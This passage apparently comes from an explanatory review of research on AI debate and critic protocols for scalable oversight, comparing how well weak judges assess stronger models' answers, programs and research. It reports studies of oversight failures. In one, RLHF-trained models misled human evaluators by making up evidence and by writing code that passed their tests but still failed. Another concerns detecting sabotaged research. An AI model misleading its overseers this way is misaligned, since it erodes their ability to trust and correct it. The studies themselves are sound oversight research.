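The parts may also need to be much easier to judge than the whole, because false alarms add up across them. A judge who is right about each of ten parts 95% of the time could approve only 60% of sound outputs, fewer than a judge who assesses the whole output and is right 70% of the time, although the second judge might miss more flaws.

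Combining the answers can be as hard as judging the parts. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a model is safe, and each has a 20% chance of being wrong. The chance that all ten are wrong is about one in ten million if their errors are independent, but it could be as high as 20% if they all rely on the same doubtful assumption. Even if every paper is correct about its own uncertainty, an overall assessment that wrongly treats the errors as independent would be badly overconfident. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing debate protocols don't handle this well because they assume that the rule for combining the answers is straightforward.

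## Whether gains on fixed options carry over

In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people choosing between two answers were right 88% of the time after a debate and 78% of the time after a consultancy. This result might carry over to research reports in three ways. Judges might be right about 88% of the reports. Debate might beat consultancy on reports too, even if the scores change. Or a critic might expose errors in a report that the judge would have missed, even if both the scores and the best protocol change.

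### The level of accuracy

Accuracy is most likely to carry over when the real job is also a choice between fixed answers. If a hospital wants help choosing between two treatments, and the experimenter tests the judge on a random sample of the hospital's past cases, the score should predict the judge's accuracy on next month's cases fairly well.

A report or a program doesn't come as one of two options, so a judge's score would change even if the judge's ability didn't. By the earlier formula for two-way choices, 88% accuracy corresponds to a d′ of about 1.7. A judge with that d′ who used the best threshold would be right about 80% of the time on single answers. This is a rough illustration, because the formula assumes two independent impressions and a judge who has watched a debate doesn't form them.

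A judge's accuracy can also vary widely between sets of multiple-choice questions. In the experiment by Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged debates between the same two models on several such sets. It was right 69.2% of the time on GPQA's science questions and 32.6% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test covering many subjects. If accuracy can halve between two multiple-choice tests, neither score is much use for predicting accuracy on essays.

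### The ranking of protocols

If open-ended work is harder to judge under every protocol, debate and consultancy could both score lower than they do on fixed options, with debate still ahead. This possibility is the most plausible reason for comparing protocols on convenient fixed-option questions.

Fixed options don't help every protocol equally. They let the experimenter assign a consultant the wrong answer half the time, which puts consultancy at a disadvantage. When Kenton and colleagues removed that disadvantage, debate had no general lead in overall accuracy.

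The ranking can also change from one set of fixed-option questions to another. In these further results from Jiang and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judges GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. SuperGPQA has graduate-level questions from 285 disciplines.

| Judge's accuracy (%) | Separate case from each model | Debate | Discussion in which models could change their answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 60.9 | 63.9 | 67.5 |
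| SuperGPQA | 66.7 | 68.3 | 64.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 58.0 | 34.7 | 38.6 |

Each row has a different winner. The gaps in the top two rows could be due to chance, but debate's 23-point deficit on Humanity's Last Exam is too large for that. Jiang and colleagues suggest that following a long exchange about a very hard question may burden the judge more than it helps. The judge's strength mattered too. Discussion beat debate by 6.3 points on average with the weakest judges, but debate was ahead by about three points with stronger ones.

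Rankings have been just as unstable on checkable tasks without fixed options. Debate lost to consultancy in 11 of the 16 comparisons that Elasky and Nakasako published in February 2026. Three months later, the same researchers reported gains from debate when they used other models and tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, calls it premature to rank oversight methods for AI agents in real use, partly because open-ended work often lacks the labels that the favourable results depended on. For now, how a protocol ranks on exam questions is weak evidence of how it would rank on research reports.

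### A critic who is free to agree

The May 2026 experiment by Elasky and colleagues is the closest test of whether a critic can help without fixed options. The judge sees only one solution, and nobody assigns the critic a side. Exact scoring is the only convenience of a two-option question that the experiment keeps.

The tasks were 976 competitive programming problems and 120 visual logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. A proposer writes a solution. A critic, another copy of the same model, reads it and commits to agreeing or disagreeing. Both then make two rounds of speeches, each without seeing the other's speech for that round. A weaker judge sees the task, the solution and the speeches, and marks the solution right or wrong. In the consultancy version, the proposer defends its solution and there is no critic.

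| Task | Proposer and critic | Judge | Proposer solves alone (%) | Judge solves alone (%) | Debate's gain over consultancy (points of macro-F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7 | 65.2 | 14.0 |
| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2 | 52.0 | −0.2 |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7 | 59.0 | 1.4 |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5 | 12.5 | 14.0 |
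| Puzzles | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5 | 28.8 | 15.7 |

The three large gains are statistically significant and the other two differences are not. The gain in the top row depends on the judge's instructions. The original ones encouraged scepticism, which led the judge to reject many correct programs. With simpler instructions, its score after consultancy rose but its score after debate hardly changed, so the gain shrank to 7.3 points. Elasky and colleagues treat 7.3 as the more reliable figure, so the gains range from about 7 to 16 points.

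Where debate helped, judges endorsed 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions and rejected correct ones about as often as before. Claude Opus 4.5 was a partial exception. It was too strict without speeches, and debate mainly led it to accept more correct solutions, an improvement that a critic required to attack every solution could not have produced.

*When does debate help a weak judge* describes a programming problem in which the critic changed the outcome. The task was to build a tree with n points whose subtree sizes add up to a given number. A point's subtree is the point plus everything below it. The smallest possible total is 2n − 1, which occurs when every other point hangs directly from the top one. The proposer's program ruled out only totals below n, so for n = 3 it treated a total of 3 as possible, although the minimum is 5.

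Without the critic, the judge worked through the sample inputs and an easy special case, found no problem and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave an input that broke the program. The judge then derived the minimum itself, traced the input and rejected the program, a check it had been able to do all along but hadn't tried.

### When the critic made a difference

Models are often better at checking solutions than at writing them, but this doesn't guarantee that a model will be a useful critic. In all five pairings, including the two in which debate didn't help, the model that played proposer and critic was more accurate when checking solutions than when solving the tasks.

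A different comparison did separate the successes from the failures. Elasky and colleagues scored the critic's decisions to agree or disagree, and compared that score with the one the judge got after seeing only the solution. In the three successful pairings, the critic scored higher than the judge, and after a debate the judge scored within three points of the critic. In the other two, the critic scored no higher than the judge, so the judge had nothing to gain by listening to it. A critic of this kind can bring a weak judge up to roughly its own level, but these results give no sign that the judge gets much further.

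The judge also has to check the critic's claims. The researchers counted how often the judge had done its own checking in transcripts where it reached the right verdict. In the successful pairings, it did so after at least 91% of the debates. With gpt-oss-20B as the judge, the rate fell from 82% after consultancy to 31% after debate, and with Qwen3-4B it fell from 67% to 53%. The programming figures come from small samples, about 20 transcripts for each type of right or wrong verdict.

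In one of gpt-oss-20B's debates, the program's formula was right for every n ≥ 1 but wrong for n = 0, and the critic pointed this out. The judge wrote a table of checks in which the program handled zero as a special case, but the program had no such case and would have printed 4. The judge dismissed the objection with high confidence, although rereading the code would have confirmed it.

Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. When the researchers removed the later speeches from the successful pairings, between 94% and 99% of the verdicts stayed the same. On the programming problems, they tried replacing the critic with a second proposer that defended its own solution. This still did worse than debate, so the gain there didn't come simply from running more models. Elasky and colleagues suggest a procedure that needs less compute, in which the judge sees one answer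 and one independent critique. The later speeches might still be useful in training, but the researchers didn't test this.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. In both failures, the critic had no advantage and the judge checked less, so the experiment can't show which mattered more. The successful pairings were also the most capable ones. Both puzzle pairings succeeded, compared with one of the three programming pairings, so the type of task may matter too. The researchers say their explanation fits these five pairings, and they call its transfer to fuzzy work an untested hypothesis.

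### From a failing input to a flawed argument

The best argument that critics will also help with essays and plans is that the judge of the tree program needed only a specific objection it could check, and free-form work has specific flaws too. Elasky and colleagues mention a scientific proposal with a hidden assumption about causes, an experiment with a confounding factor, and a long text whose sections contradict each other. A reader who would never have noticed the contradiction can compare the two passages once someone points to them.

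*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) uses the same idea to compare models on open-ended tasks that the evaluator can't fully understand. Judges decide only whether a specific, falsifiable claim is correct, rather than grading a whole answer. The paper argues that this makes them less likely to be swayed by an answer's style.

The main objection is that a judge can conclude less from a correct criticism of an essay than from a correct criticism of a program. In a programming competition, one failing input makes the whole program wrong. But an essay can be excellent despite a wrong date, or badly argued even though all its facts are right. So after confirming a criticism of an essay, the judge still has to decide how much it matters.

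*When does debate help a weak judge* reports that in pilot debates on maths problems, models often reached the right final answer through steps that made no sense. The same thing happened on olympiad problems from the previous few months, which the researchers collected to test whether the models had memorised the answers. A critic could therefore be right that the reasoning was flawed even when the answer it objected to was correct. The researchers plan to try maths problems marked against a rubric next, because the judge can check each item in the rubric.

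A critic also has to be better than the judge at spotting bad work, which is hard to establish on open-ended tasks. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, compared AI reviews of research articles with human reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews did better on every measure they could construct, including preference. Dolan (2026) reports in a news article, *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*, that former journal editors and an AI judge usually preferred the AI reviews without knowing who had written them. These results are encouraging, but people can prefer a review that leads them to the wrong verdict.

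In a study submitted on December 3, 2026, Yuxiang Wei and colleagues had eight models review 1,404 papers submitted to machine-learning conferences, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #20* (2026). Even together, the eight reviews missed 33% to 47% of the weaknesses that human reviewers had identified. Nine AI systems then decided whether to accept each paper. All nine went against the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they read the AI reviews and on 5.8% when they read the human ones.

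This could mean that AI critics share blind spots and pass them on to every judge. But conferences normally base their decisions on the human reviews, so a judge who reads those reviews will agree with the conference more often. The study measures agreement with people's decisions, some of which may have been wrong.

Planting errors avoids that problem, but someone still has to decide whether a review written in ordinary prose has identified them. With a program, the experimenter can run the tests. For each of two fields, astrophysics and machine learning, *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) uses 45 copies of papers with planted errors and 15 clean copies. A panel of three models decides whether the reviews identified the errors. The panel had to judge 34.9% of the errors again with the paper attached, mostly because its first judgment was uncertain.

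Yudelson, Oza and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Research Sabotage with Debate & Slopvestigators*, found that debate had little or no benefit over a lone judge in telling sound research from sabotaged research.

### People who already know the model's answer

In a two-option debate, the experimenter can hide which answer the model prefers from the judge. This isn't possible with an essay or a plan, because the judge has to read the model's work to assess it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, studied how knowing the model's preferred answer affects human judges. They still used two-option questions, about law, medicine and Lojban, but told people that the model was usually but not always right.

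In one study, 192 people recruited online each answered four questions, chosen so that GPT-3.5's answers were right 75% of the time. The participants were right 55% of the time before talking to the model and 71% afterwards. This was a large improvement, but they would have done better by accepting the model's answer every time.

Half of these people had also read an argument for each option before the conversation, much like a debate with one speech per side. They scored 73% and the others scored 69%, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. On the questions the model got wrong, however, people who had read both arguments were clearly more accurate. Recchia and colleagues hadn't planned this comparison, so it needs repeating. Kenton and colleagues' model judges showed a similar pattern when debaters chose their own answers.

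The other study gave people more time and better sources. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who answered 48 questions each over several weeks. For each question, they read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also received a list, written by GPT-4, of things to look up to check its answer. People with the list were right 73% of the time and people without it 74%, while GPT-4's own answers were right 75% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions on the lists were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction, which may be one reason the lists didn't help.

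After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. The same was true of a later group paid $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues think people took any fact that supported part of the model's reasoning as support for its conclusion. Ten other people, who did the research without seeing GPT-4's answers, scored 73% on average. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main study, but two others scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show that the model's answers held the best researchers back.

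Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the data from Bowman and colleagues' 2022 experiment, in which people using a chat model did better than the people or the model alone. On the MMLU questions, participants who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to be right. This suggests that many participants answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy works when people know things the model doesn't, which becomes rarer as models improve. But people probably asked more about questions they found hard, which could also explain the result. The reanalysis also doesn't explain the gain on QuALITY.

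These studies used simple forms of help and models that are now old, but they raise doubt about whether Elasky and colleagues' result applies to people. The critic in Elasky and colleagues' study helped only judges who checked its claims, and all of those judges were models. In 2025, Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better under any protocol than with a modern leading model that chose and defended its own answer.

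An earlier experiment shows that training can make this problem worse, and that the problem also occurs outside fixed-answer questions. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Wen, Zhong and colleagues gave people between three and ten minutes to judge models' work from before and after ordinary RLHF training. The training made the models more convincing without making them better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by 24.1 percentage points on QuALITY reading questions and 18.3 points on programming problems.

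The models misled people differently on the two tasks. On the reading questions, they picked out favourable evidence or made it up. On the programming problems, they wrote code that passed the tests the human evaluators thought of, but was harder to read and still failed in some cases. Comparing the two increases doesn't isolate the effect of format, because the subject matter and the checks available to people also differed. The increases still suggest that a weakness found with fixed answers is worth looking for in free-form work, even if it appears differently there.

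### What a result on checkable tasks predicts

Arcadia Alignment started with checkable tasks because it believed that if debate training failed on those, it would almost certainly fail on fuzzy ones. It reasoned that fuzzy tasks have everything that makes a program hard to judge, plus disagreement about what counts as good. If a judge won't check whether a program handles an input of zero, it probably won't check whether an essay's main source supports the essay's conclusion.

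A made-up example shows why failure would then be more informative than success. Suppose you think a protocol has a 30% chance of working on fuzzy tasks. You also think its chance of working on checkable tasks is 95% if it works on fuzzy ones and 50% if it doesn't. By Bayes' rule, a success on checkable tasks raises your 30% to 45%, while a failure lowers it to 4%.

This depends on the 95%, which may be too high. A protocol can fail on checkable tasks for reasons that don't apply elsewhere. A judge who can follow a program's logic may learn nothing from a critic, but still need one to assess a research plan. The tests may be wrong, as they were for many of the programs in Elasky and Nakasako's experiment, or the final answer may be right despite bad reasoning, as in the maths pilots. If the 95% were 70%, a failure would leave a 20% chance that the protocol works on fuzzy tasks, which might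 be enough to justify testing it there. The reason for the failure therefore matters, because a judge that ignores a correct objection is a worse sign than a critic that knows no more than the judge.

Success on checkable tasks is weaker evidence about open-ended ones because experimenters use the answer key to notice and fix problems as well as to score the judge. *When does debate help a weak judge* explains that instructions encouraging scepticism had led the judge to reject many more correct programs without catching many more incorrect ones. The researchers could see this because they knew which programs were correct. On research plans, which have no answer key, the same instructions might have seemed to work, because a judge that rejects more work can seem more careful. The researchers also couldn't have measured whether the critic was better than the judge, which is the check they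 recommend before using debate on a new kind of task.

Success on a fuzzy task is also not always enough to show that gains carry over. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish fuzzy tasks that people judge well, such as recognising a bus in a picture, from those they systematically misjudge. They put writing in the first group, so they don't take models' progress at writing as evidence that training on checkable tasks carries over to the second group. They also point out that if nobody can evaluate the results of a task, nobody can directly measure whether an ability has carried over to it.

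They propose two kinds of task that could stand in for the hard cases. The first is work that an expert can judge and a non-expert can't, as in sandwiching, though the experts' judgments are only reliable to the extent that they agree. The second is research that people finished after the model's training data ends. A judge could assess the plan for an experiment and predict the result, with or without a critic, and the experimenter could then compare that prediction with what the experiment found. This would provide a known answer for part of a fuzzy task, although results depend partly on luck and don't always reflect the quality of the plan.
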